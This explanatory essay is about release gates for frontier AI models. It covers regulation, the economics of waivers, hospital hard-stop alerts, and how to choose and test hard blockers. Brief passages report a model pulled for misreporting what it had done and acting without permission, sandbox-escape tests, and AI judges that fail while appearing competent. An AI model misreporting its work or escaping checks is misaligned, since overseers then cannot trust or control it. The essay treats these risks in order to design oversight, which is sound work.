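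The code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. In its fourth commitment, signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. These are large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. For each risk, the developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

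If a risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before proceeding. That may mean adding safeguards, restricting the model, withholding it or withdrawing it from the market. The developer must then assess the risks again.

The developer writes and applies these criteria itself, as OpenAI does with "acceptable" in its Frontier Governance Framework, so an executive who thinks a risk is tolerable does not need to request a waiver.

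In the EU, a regulator outside the company can challenge a developer's judgement. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that fails to comply up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model, so a mistaken judgement may stand until the Commission learns enough to challenge it.

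### What US states require of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report on new models and serious incidents. The state does not approve releases, and no test result bars one by law.

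California enforces whatever waiver rule a company has written for itself, so a company with a strict framework takes on more legal risk than one with a loose framework. Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing a model if attackers get past its refusals in more than 1 attempt in 100, and they succeed in 7 in 100. Releasing the model would break the framework and therefore California law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework also let the chief executive accept any remaining risk, the same release could be lawful.

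The company can also amend its framework, but it has to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore relax the limit, release the model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. The explanation would still be on record, and SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

New York came closer to a ban. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by means such as a biological weapon. A developer could not have avoided the rule by writing a permissive framework. But the developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable,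 and might have learned only in court that the state disagreed.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on deployment and relies instead on published frameworks and reports. Illinois' SB 315 appears to follow the same approach and add outside audits, without barring releases.

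### The White House accord and proposals for federal law

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored a bad assessment would face no legal penalty under it.

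Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but also wants legislation. He argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress from July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. The company could not waive such an order, but the secretary could decide not to issue one, so this power is closer to a veto than to a hard blocker.

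Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Failing a refusal test 7 times in 100 would not meet that standard by itself, because the government would also have to show what the failures were likely to lead to.

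Amodei went further in an outline published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals, including risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally, and independent tests that could lead the government to block an unsafe model. He also suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself.

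Another of his rules would let the authorities block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. This is closer to a hard blocker than anything in the state laws, because a company could not get past the limit by accepting the risk. The rule's effect would depend heavily on details that the outline leaves to Congress, such as where the limits lie, what counts as a matching improvement, and whether officials must block a model over the limit or can choose not to.

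Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules than the federal minimum, but Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's earlier draft would override some state AI laws. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing development is not enough and wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal within hours of Amodei's, calling for limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with reliable ways to monitor a model's behaviour. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, much as a fail-closed gate does.

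But the proposal does not specify who would judge the demonstration, and InfoCom notes that it also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as accepting that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". If the developer exercises that judgement, the proposal has the same weakness as OpenAI's present rules.

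OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next fragment of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor scores lower. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the reciprocal of their geometric mean.

A number like this has its own problems, even if it looks harder to argue with than "acceptable". InfoCom, drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without crossing the limit. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator would need to run the measurement itself before it could hold a company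 to the limit.

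## Whether any blocker should be beyond waiver

OpenAI's chief executive can accept a risk that the company's safety advisers reject, and a US agency's chief AI officer can waive a test that would take too long. Either might use this power wisely. The argument for removing it entirely comes mostly from economics, where researchers have long asked why a government or a saver might do better with fewer choices.

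### Why a good rule looks bad on launch day

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use houses on a flood plain to explain the problem. A government would prefer that nobody build there, but once the houses exist, its best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, even at great expense. People foresee this, so they build there, and army engineers then build the levees. If everyone knew the government would never build levees, sensible people would live somewhere else.

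The government in this story picks the best available policy at every stage and still gets a result it didn't want, because people based their earlier choices on what they expected it to do later. A plan made in advance can take those expectations into account. Once the houses are built, no decision about levees can change where they are, so a government that decides at that point ignores how its policy affects where people build. Deciding at each stage works as well as planning ahead only if people don't respond to the policy they expect, or if their response doesn't affect the outcome.

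The same thing can happen with a release. In an invented example, engineers learn in March that their product may leak customer records, and fixing it then would cost $200,000. If they don't fix it, tests will find the leak in June, when a fix would delay the launch and cost $600,000. Releasing the product with the leak would cause $400,000 in expected harm. An executive who can waive the finding will therefore release it, which is the right choice in June. The engineers expect this in March, so they work on something else instead of fixing the leak.

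If nobody can waive the finding, the engineers know the leak will cause a $600,000 delay, so they fix it for $200,000. The company is $200,000 better off because the executive lost a power she would have used correctly.

This only works if the engineers know about the blocker months before launch, believe it will hold, and can do something about the fault.

Kydland and Prescott wanted to limit discretion even for policymakers who are not "stupid or evil". An executive whose bonus depends on the launch is a further problem, because she may waive the finding in June even when launching would do more harm than delaying. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and suggested making the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies.

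### A floor with discretion above it

Someone who gives up a choice in advance can't respond to new information that may arrive later. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how much freedom a person should leave themselves when they will have to divide a sum of money between immediate spending and saving. The person will learn how pressing the need to spend is only when the day comes, and nobody else can check it. They will also be tempted that day to spend too much.

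When planning ahead, the person values spending *c* and saving *k* at θU(*c*) + W(*k*). U and W measure the satisfaction from spending and saving, and θ is the strength of the need to spend. On the day, the person values them at θU(*c*) + βW(*k*), where β is less than 1, so savings count for less than they should. A smaller β means a stronger temptation to spend.

A tempted person with need θ makes the same choice as an untempted person with need θ/β. Suppose β is 0.5 and no genuine need exceeds 2. Someone with a need of 0.8 spends like an untempted person with a need of 1.6, which is too much, but a need of 1.6 does sometimes occur. Someone with a need of 1.5 spends as if it were 3, which is more than any genuine need. Letting this person choose freely among the highest levels of spending gains nothing, because those levels are excessive for any genuine need.

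Amador and colleagues conclude that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. People with the greatest needs all save just that minimum. The minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger.

A floor with complete freedom above it is the best plan only if it is also true that greater needs do not become rare too quickly. If *f*(θ) is the density of needs, then θ*f*′(θ)/*f*(θ) must be at least −(2 − β)/(1 − β) for all needs up to the point where the floor starts to bind. When β is 0.5, the limit is −3, so a need that is 1 per cent greater may be at most about 3 per cent less common. When β is 0.8, the limit is −6, which is easier to meet. If the condition fails, the person can do better by also ruling out some options above the floor.

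The result also depends on the person's need being private. If an outsider could verify it, the rule could list the circumstances that justify more spending. The direction of the temptation must be known, and there must be a limit to how great a genuine need can be. Without that limit, complete freedom is sometimes best.

Amador and colleagues apply the same model to a government that knows better than its citizens how useful public spending would be, but also wants to spend more than they do. In this case, the floor on savings becomes a cap on spending. An executive facing a launch is in much the same position, because she knows things that the people who wrote the rules cannot check, such as how badly a customer needs the product, and she leans predictably towards release. For some findings, such as one clinic being able to read another's records, no plausible urgency would justify going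 ahead. The clinic company's four-tier scheme similarly combines a ban on leaked records that even the board cannot waive with discretion over matters such as a slow response.

The comparison fails because a saver knows exactly how much is in the account and never falls below the floor by mistake, whereas a company has only test results, some of which will be wrong. The model of Amador and colleagues has no false blocks, so it gives no basis for judging how many are acceptable when a blocker cannot be waived.

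### How false blocks change the answer

In another invented example, a company counts the loss from delaying a release as 1. On the same scale, 20 per cent of its blocked releases have an expected harm of 0.5, 50 per cent have an expected harm of 3, and 30 per cent have an expected harm of 20. The releases with an expected harm of 0.5 are false blocks, because the loss from delaying them is greater than the expected harm from releasing them.

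An executive with perfect judgement would waive the blocker only for releases that would cause harm of 0.5, and her average loss would be 0.9. A pressured executive releases whenever the harm is below 5, so she also waives the blocker for releases that would cause harm of 3 and stops only the worst. Her average loss is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.9. A hard blocker delays every release, so the loss is always 1.0. In this example, a company that lets no one waive the blocker loses only 0.1 more than it would with perfect judgement.

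Now suppose the tests are cruder and the shares are 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The loss with the pressured executive is 0.9, which is lower than with the hard blocker.

| Shares of blocked releases with harm of 0.5, 3 and 20 | Pressured executive | Hard blocker | Perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Compared with a hard blocker, the executive saves 0.5 on every false block and loses 2 on every release with harm of 3. The hard blocker therefore results in a lower total loss unless false blocks outnumber those releases by more than four to one. Better tests favour the hard blocker.

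The worst releases don't affect the comparison because it assumes, in the executive's favor, that she always stops them. If she misjudged one in ten of them and let it through, each mistake would cost 19 more than a delay. Her average cost would rise from 0.9 to 0.995 with the cruder tests, eliminating nearly all of her advantage, and from 1.9 to 2.47 with the better tests. A company would need a long record to know how often its executives misjudge rare disasters, and most don't have one.

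The example also treats the mix of blocked releases as fixed. If Kydland and Prescott are right, a hard blocker changes the mix, because engineers fix more real faults before a release reaches the gate. A higher proportion of the remaining blocks will then be false. A company that looked only at those blocks could repeal a working blocker because it seemed only to cause delays.

### Alerts that doctors could hardly get past

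Hospitals have tried something close to hard blockers. Their software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, but doctors immediately dismiss up to 95 per cent of these alerts, according to research described in Bresnick's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. Most of the alerts are of little value, so doctors stop reading them, including the important ones.

Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested a much firmer alert in a randomised trial of 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert made it nearly impossible for clinicians to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can raise the risk of bleeding in patients who take warfarin. A control group continued with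 the hospitals' standard practice.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the group with the near-hard stop, 111 of 194 alerts succeeded (57.2 per cent), compared with 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5 per cent). The near-hard stop was therefore about four times as effective, although clinicians still reordered the drug after the other 83 alerts.

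The trial began in August 2006 and ended early, in February 2007. Four patients in the near-hard-stop group had waited for a drug they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's review board stopped the trial over these delays, though none of the four patients came to harm.

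The trial is good evidence that a near-hard stop changes what people do, but poor evidence on whether patients were better off, because the main result was a count of prescriptions. There were four delays among 194 alerts, or about one in 50, which might have been justified if the alert prevented a few serious bleeds. But the board could identify the patients who waited, while nobody could say who would otherwise have bled. A company has the same difficulty, since everyone notices a late launch but nobody can point to the accident that the delay prevented.

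Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider research, 32 articles in all, in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. They counted alerts that a third party can override as hard stops, so some of the systems they studied were closer to blockers that somebody else can waive. Bresnick reports that 11 of the 15 studies of how hospitals delivered care found an improvement. Four studies compared hard stops with alerts that doctors could dismiss by giving a reason. Hard stops did better in three and no differently in the fourth, which concerned orders for restraining patients. No study compared how often patients suffered adverse events under the two kinds of alert.

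Some clinicians worked around the hard stops. In one study, doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, and some avoided the template. In another, the researchers suspected that staff entered false data to stay below the threshold for an alert. Many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when that left contradictory records. Users accepted hard stops more readily where hospitals involved them, responded quickly to complaints and revised the design several times. One study attributed the good reception of its hard stop to how rarely it appeared.

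Later work on alerts in general has mostly been favourable. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing and most of those measuring patients' outcomes reported a benefit. It notes the delays in the Philadelphia trial as an exception, along with a rise in surgical infections at a hospital that used an alert to shorten antibiotic courses around heart surgery. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) recommends that hospitals include doctors and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, so that staff have less reason to work around them.

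### How far a release resembles a prescription

A prescription can be more urgent than most software releases. The four patients in Philadelphia needed a drug within days, while a clinic that has managed without an appointment agent for years can usually manage for another month. Releases that repair something already in use are an important exception. If attackers are breaking into the current version, delaying the repair is dangerous, and a company that treated it like any other release could repeat the hospitals' mistake.

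Doctors also see so many warnings that they stop distinguishing between them. A company that makes a few major releases a year is unlikely to have that problem at its final gate, but engineers whose automatic checks run on every small code change could easily develop the same habit.

The motives also differ, which limits what we can learn about pressure from the hospital figures. A doctor who overrides an alert generally believes that the patient needs the drug, and has no bonus that depends on the decision. The high rate of dismissed alerts is therefore mainly evidence of bad alerts. An executive may face both a poor test and a strong temptation to override it, and no hospital trial has reproduced that combination.

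The workarounds probably carry over best to AI companies, because they don't depend on greed or urgency. People who thought a rule was pointless entered whatever got them past it. Similarly, a tester at an AI company might drop two awkward conversations from the test set, or a manager might classify a new model as a minor update so that it skips the gate.

### Objections to hard blockers

No list of rules covers everything that might happen. Halac and Yared argue that fiscal constitutions cannot prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be best. Suppose a new version of the clinic agent fixes a security hole that criminals are using, but nobody can run the test for leaked records because the test system is down. A hard blocker would keep the clinics on the vulnerable version.

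The company can prepare for this surprise by exempting any release that demonstrably leaves users safer than the version they already have. It can also switch the agent off, since stopping a system never requires a waiver. Neither measure helps with other kinds of surprise. Eventually, a hard blocker will stop a release that everyone involved in the decision correctly believes is safe. If the company isn't willing to accept that in advance, it should not call the blocker hard.

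Competition makes the loss harder to accept. If a careful company waits, a less careful rival may win its customers and set the industry's standards, and the public could end up worse off. OpenAI's framework allows for something like this by letting the company adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a riskier system. In the invented example, suppose that falling behind raises the true loss from a delay from 1 to 4. With the better tests, the hard blocker now leads to an average loss of 4.0, while the pressured executive's average loss is 2.8, the same as with perfect judgement.

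So the objection is sound if the danger from the rival is real. But an executive who wants to launch has a strong incentive to believe that it is, and much of what a company loses by waiting is revenue rather than public safety. Rivals can also make the same argument about each other until none of them holds anything back. A company can partly answer the objection by reserving hard blockers for harm so severe that waiting is right even if competitors behave badly. In the example, delaying a release that would cause harm of 20 is still the better choice when the delay leads to a loss of 4.

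Hard blockers may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. A director who votes for a waiver has to defend it, but when no one can waive a blocker, the executive can say she had no choice and the tester can say he only ran the test. The people who wrote the rule may have left. Everyone may also treat a passed test as proof that the product is safe.

A hard blocker need not remove personal responsibility, because it settles only when a release must stop. Someone still has to approve a release that passes, and should be named as responsible for it. The company can also give each blocker an owner who must defend its wording and its test. Waivers can diffuse responsibility too, particularly when a committee signs one and each member relies on the others. An executive who cannot waive a finding can also tell an investor who demands a waiver that she has no power to grant it, which may discourage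 such demands.

The most troublesome objection to blockers that no one can waive is that they may discourage testers from reporting problems. A tester who knows that the board can waive a finding may report it freely and let the directors decide. If the finding would automatically stop a launch that colleagues' jobs depend on, the tester might call a borderline answer acceptable or avoid looking too closely. The false entries in the hospital studies suggest that this worry is realistic.

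A team may also be tempted to repeat a test and keep the best result. If a faulty model fails a test 80 per cent of the time and the team runs it five times, the model has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), even if the team conducts each run honestly.

A fail-closed gate removes the incentive to skip tests. The company can also log every run automatically and have the testers report to someone outside the launch team. These measures work well for tests that a machine can score, such as whether one clinic's account can open another's records, but less well when a person must decide whether a reply about a sore throat counts as medical advice. This is a good reason to avoid hard blockers for findings that depend on such judgements, even when the possible harm is serious.

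### Waivers that are costly and public

A company can also keep the power to waive a blocker but make it burdensome to use. Economists have studied a version of this for central banks. A government that wants low inflation appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. That banker will do too little for the economy in a severe slump, so the government keeps the right to dismiss the banker but suffers some loss if it does. In ordinary times, dismissal isn't worth the loss, so the banker can hold firm. In an extreme crisis it would be worth it, and the banker, knowing this, gives way before the government acts.

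A company could similarly appoint a safety lead who is stricter than its board. The directors could overrule the safety lead only after paying for an outside evaluation, voting by name, and publishing the evaluation's finding and their reasons before the launch. They would rarely do all this for a small gain, but they could still act in an emergency, and a sensible safety lead would probably help them find a safe way to do it.

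In the cost model, suppose that the embarrassment and effort of a public waiver weigh on the pressured executive as much as a harm of 3 would. She then releases only when the harm is below 2, rather than below 5 as before. She therefore waives only the false blocks, as an executive with perfect judgement would. If each waiver also costs the company 0.2 in fees and staff time, the average cost is 0.94 with the better tests and 0.76 with the cruder ones. The hard blocker's average cost is 1.0 in both cases, so the costly waiver is better even when false blocks are uncommon.

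The theory of commitment offers some support for this. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the results of Amador and colleagues. They showed that the best plan can include options that deliberately waste money, and that it can require the waste when need is greatest. A person who has to waste money in order to spend more will do it only when the need is strong. A costly waiver uses the same principle, but some of the cost can pay for something useful, such as an independent evaluation.

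Publishing waivers has other benefits. If a company publishes 12 waivers of the same blocker in a year, outsiders can ask whether the test is faulty or the directors are careless. Because the company can waive a blocker openly, it has less reason to disguise a waiver as a reclassification, and testers have less reason to soften a finding. Customers learn what risk the directors accepted on their behalf. If people quietly get round a hard blocker, outsiders get none of this information.

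However, the result depends on setting the penalty for a waiver correctly. In the example, the penalty must feel to the executive like at least 2, or she will still release products with harm of 3, and less than 4.5, or she won't waive the false blocks. That range changes with the pressure she is under. Suppose an approaching rival or a cash shortage makes her willing to release whenever the harm is below 10. With the same penalty of 3, she releases whenever the harm is below 7, and the average loss with the better tests is 2.04.

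If the pressure is great enough that she would accept any harm below 25, she takes the penalty and releases everything, including the products with a harm of 20. The average loss is then 7.8, compared with 1.0 for the hard blocker. Companies cannot know in advance how great the pressure will be, and it tends to be greatest for the most important launches, as it was before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

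The embarrassment of publishing a waiver also becomes a weaker deterrent once people expect the directors to grant one. Governments have met this problem when they promised to hold a currency at a set rate but could break the promise if they accepted the political damage. If traders expect a government to give way, they sell the currency, which makes the promise more expensive to keep and giving way more attractive. The government may end up worse off than if it had been unable to break the promise. At a company, engineers who expect a waiver may leave a fault unfixed, so that by launch day the directors face a long delay and the embarrassment seems minor by comparison. Later waivers will probably also attract less attention than the first.

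Some blockers are too easy to waive from the start. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital where doctors could use a password to get past certain alerts. Typing a password takes effort but does not by itself require anyone to defend the decision to an outsider. US agencies publish their waivers for high-impact AI, which puts more pressure on officials than a password does, but mainly through embarrassment.

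For most blockers, a public waiver with consequences for whoever grants it is better, because tests are imperfect and companies cannot foresee every case. A blocker that no one can waive is justified where the harm would be grave, the test rarely stops a good product, engineers can fix the problem it finds, and delay does little damage. It is most valuable where the company doubts that any consequences would keep its own directors from granting a waiver under enough pressure.

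The clinic company's rule on leaked records fits this description, since a machine can score the test and the engineers needed only an afternoon to run it. The finding about chest pain is less clear-cut. A missed message could kill someone, which seems to justify a hard blocker, but a nurse who reads every message can catch the ones the agent loses. Banning a waiver would also prevent a cautious three-clinic launch that might be quite safe. The company would do better to let the board waive that finding, provided the directors have to publish it and explain to the patients why they went ahead.

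## Choosing the blockers and writing the tests

A company that accepts the case for a few hard blockers still has to decide which findings should block a release and write a test for each. The details of the test matter as much as the choice of findings. For example, a rule that a model must fail in fewer than 1 trial in 200 can stop nearly half of the good models or let a bad one through, depending on how many trials the company runs and how often it may try again.

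### Four criteria

A release blocker should address harm that is severe and hard to reverse. If the clinic agent books the wrong appointment, a receptionist can rebook it, but if it reveals a patient's HIV test to another clinic, nobody can undo the disclosure. When the company can repair the damage after release, it has less reason to take the decision away from its directors.

Two testers should reach the same result from the same evidence. If they don't, the power to waive a blocker passes from the board to whichever tester reads the transcripts. A company can check this in advance by giving two testers the same transcripts and comparing their answers.

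Zeloni and colleagues require something similar before an AI judge, a model that grades answers, may block a release. Two people independently label at least 100 cases, and their agreement with each other is the most agreement anyone can expect from the AI judge. At least 30 per cent of the cases must have the rarer outcome. Without that mix, two testers who passed everything without reading it would appear to agree very well.

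The test should also rarely stop a safe release, because nobody can override a hard blocker when it is wrong. Finally, engineers should know how to clear the finding. If they don't, the blocker may amount to a permanent ban on the product, and the company should decide on such a ban openly before launch week.

A finding that fails one of these criteria can remain an ordinary blocker, which a higher tier may waive. The company can also often split the finding, making the part anyone can check a hard blocker and leaving the rest to judgement.

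### Four candidates

The strongest candidate for a blocker is a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on someone's judgement of what "sufficiently" means here, but two test results would leave less room for argument. For example, if a model scored above a set threshold on a test of how well it helps people make known pathogens, the company could not release it unless attackers got past its refusals in fewer than 0.5 per cent of attempts. An attempt would count as successful if the reply contained any step from a list that biologists wrote before the test.

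This finding should be a hard blocker because engineers can clear it by improving the refusals or adding a filter. If the capability test is wrong and the model isn't dangerous, the company will have paid for some unnecessary safeguards but can still release the product. A biologist's broader opinion that the safeguards seem weak should stay waivable, because another biologist may disagree.

A missing evaluation is easy to recognise because anyone can check whether a result exists and belongs to the current version. The usual way to clear this blocker is to run the test. The seriousness of the gap depends on what the test would have measured, so a missing result should have the same status as a failed result on the same test. No one may waive a missing pathogen test, but a release engineer may waive a missing test of response times.

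Theft of a model's weights is severe and irreversible, since the company cannot recall a copy and the thief can try to train it to stop refusing harmful requests. But "risk of theft" is too vague for a hard blocker. Two security experts could inspect the same data centre and disagree about whether a foreign intelligence service could break in. If experts would never rule out a break-in, the blocker would prevent every release.

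The company can require specific protections instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several that an auditor could check, including encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed access logs. The absence of any one of these could be a hard blocker. The company could also hire a team to try to break in and copy a dummy file off the servers. That test has a clear pass or fail, so a successful break-in could be a hard blocker too. OpenAI runs a similar test on its training systems, in which its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside them. The board should receive the remaining estimate, of how capable a thief would need to be to steal the weights, and may accept the risk. This gate also has to come well before the public launch, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as the model is trained.

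A drop in honesty scores is the weakest candidate for a hard blocker. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of honesty problems. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less truthful than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman attributed the decision to the "normal course" of business. OpenAI's published frameworks contain no hard blocker on honesty, so ordinary judgement seems to have been enough to stop this release.

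A senior tier should be able to waive a drop in the honesty score, because the harm from dishonesty varies widely. A false claim to have checked the spelling usually does far less harm than a false claim to have warned a nurse. Scores also move by chance. When Zeloni and colleagues simulated new versions that were no better or worse than the old ones, their stricter setting still blocked 24 to 49 per cent of them or sent them to review. There is also no dependable way to fix the problem that a drop reveals. OpenAI hopes to train GPT-6.1's base model further, but this may not make it more honest.

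Dishonesty could still justify a hard blocker in one narrow case, when the clinic agent falsely claims to have told a nurse about a patient's chest pain. Such a claim could kill someone, and a program can check it against the message log. Engineers can fix the problem by having the messaging software, rather than the model, confirm that the message went out.

| Finding | Severe and hard to reverse? | Would two testers agree? | Few false blocks? | Known way to clear it? | Class |
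|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability without matching safeguards | Yes | Yes, with set limits for both tests | Yes, with enough trials | Improve the safeguards | Hard |
| Missing evaluation | Depends on the test | Yes | No, but they are cheap to clear | Run the test | Same as a failed result |
| Stolen-weights risk: missing protection or successful break-in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Add the protection or close the route | Hard |
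| Stolen-weights risk: estimate of what a thief could do | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Waivable by the board |
| Drop in honesty scores | Sometimes | Often not | No | Uncertain | Waivable by a senior tier |

### Why one failure has to be enough

A list of hard blockers works only if the release depends on every item. A team can enforce this by scoring each mandatory check 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, then multiplying the scores. The product is 1 only if every check passes, so excellent results elsewhere cannot make up for one failure.

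*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) applies this logic to AI agents at work. Its "runtime assurance contract" is a written policy that determines, before each important action, whether the agent may take it. Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if all of them pass. Other scores can help decide what happens next, such as a retry or a referral to a person, but they can't authorise the action.

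He compares this with a worked example from a software vendor's documentation. The example multiplies three risk probabilities by weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, adds the results, and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be asking for someone's login details scores only 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, if nothing else about it looks suspicious, so it gets through.

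A weighted sum has this problem only when its threshold is too high. Zabolotnii proves that if each alarm is either on or off, and each sometimes goes off alone, the weighted sum makes the same decisions as the list of checks exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. At a threshold of 0.25, any one alarm is enough to stop the action, but at 0.6 it takes at least two. A company can keep its scoring system if it sets the threshold low enough, though a list of checks is easier to read and harder to get wrong.

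Zabolotnii tested the rule on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent tried to change a file. The vendor's settings let through 56 of the 63 changes that should have been blocked outright, and the list of checks let through none. But a weighted sum with settings tuned in hindsight did exactly as well as the list. The list had missed 7 of 24 other changes that needed human review, until Zabolotnii revised the checks and reran the same cases.

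A harder trial used 79 bad changes written by another company's AI model, which had not seen the checks. The list let through 35, though some of those were harmless or outside the checks' scope. Of the 62 changes the checks were meant to catch, they missed 16, and the tuned score missed the same 16. Requiring every check to pass doesn't catch a fault that no check tests for.

The rest of the contract is a proposal. Zabolotnii describes how it might work in hospitals, factories and courts but has not tried it there. In a further synthetic trial with 72 attempted actions, every decision was correct under both the contract and a conventional program with the same features.

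Zeloni and colleagues apply the rule to releases. Their fixed list of critical failures includes missing source documents, personal data, leaked passwords and successful attempts to hijack the model's instructions. A critical failure in even one test case blocks the whole version. They tested the AI judge on public data and the statistical part of the gate in simulations, but have not shown that the fixed list prevents harm. The list also includes answers in the wrong format, which look out of place by the four criteria because they are easy to detect but seldom do serious or lasting damage.

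### Missing and out-of-date results

A company with a fail-closed gate has to define what counts as a missing result, which can include a test too small to settle the question. Under Srivastava's framework, the company sets its limit before the test and treats a claim as supported only if the upper confidence bound is within that limit. A model with no failures in 100 trials has an upper bound of about 3 per cent, so if the limit is 0.5 per cent, the claim is "unresolved". Srivastava does not permit full deployment while a claim about severe harm is unresolved.

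Test results also go out of date. Srivastava ties each result to the exact configuration the company tested, including the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions, and gives it a review date. Permission to operate may not continue after the evidence for it goes out of date.

How a change affects the evidence depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relied on the changed component. By default, a major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a new test, and a small patch requires someone to confirm that the evidence still holds. If the evidence relied on the component only slightly, even a major change requires at most a review. For example, a new login system for the clinic agent would void the test for leaked records, but a new greeting probably would not.

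These defaults are untested, and Srivastava acknowledges that fifty small patches can add up to a different product without any one of them requiring a new test. A company should therefore also limit how many patches it allows before testing again. A fixed expiry date has the same effect and is simpler to check.

Approvals need to expire too. In Zabolotnii's contract, a reviewer's approval lapses if the agent's input, output, software or rules change before the agent acts. In the 18 scenarios he wrote to check this part of the design, the full contract handled all 18 as intended, while a version that kept old approvals after such changes handled 13. Zeloni and colleagues also apply this principle to the AI judge that scores the system. If the company switches to a different judge or a supplier updates the judge's model, the company must validate the new version before using its scores to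 block releases.

This precaution matters because a bad judge can look competent. Zeloni and colleagues had two AI judges score 1,200 answers for faithfulness to their source documents. The cheaper judge scored a faithful answer above an unfaithful one only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Yet it never returned a malformed result, and its explanations were plausible. The stronger judge ranked such pairs correctly 78 per cent of the time overall, but only 62 per cent on legal contracts.

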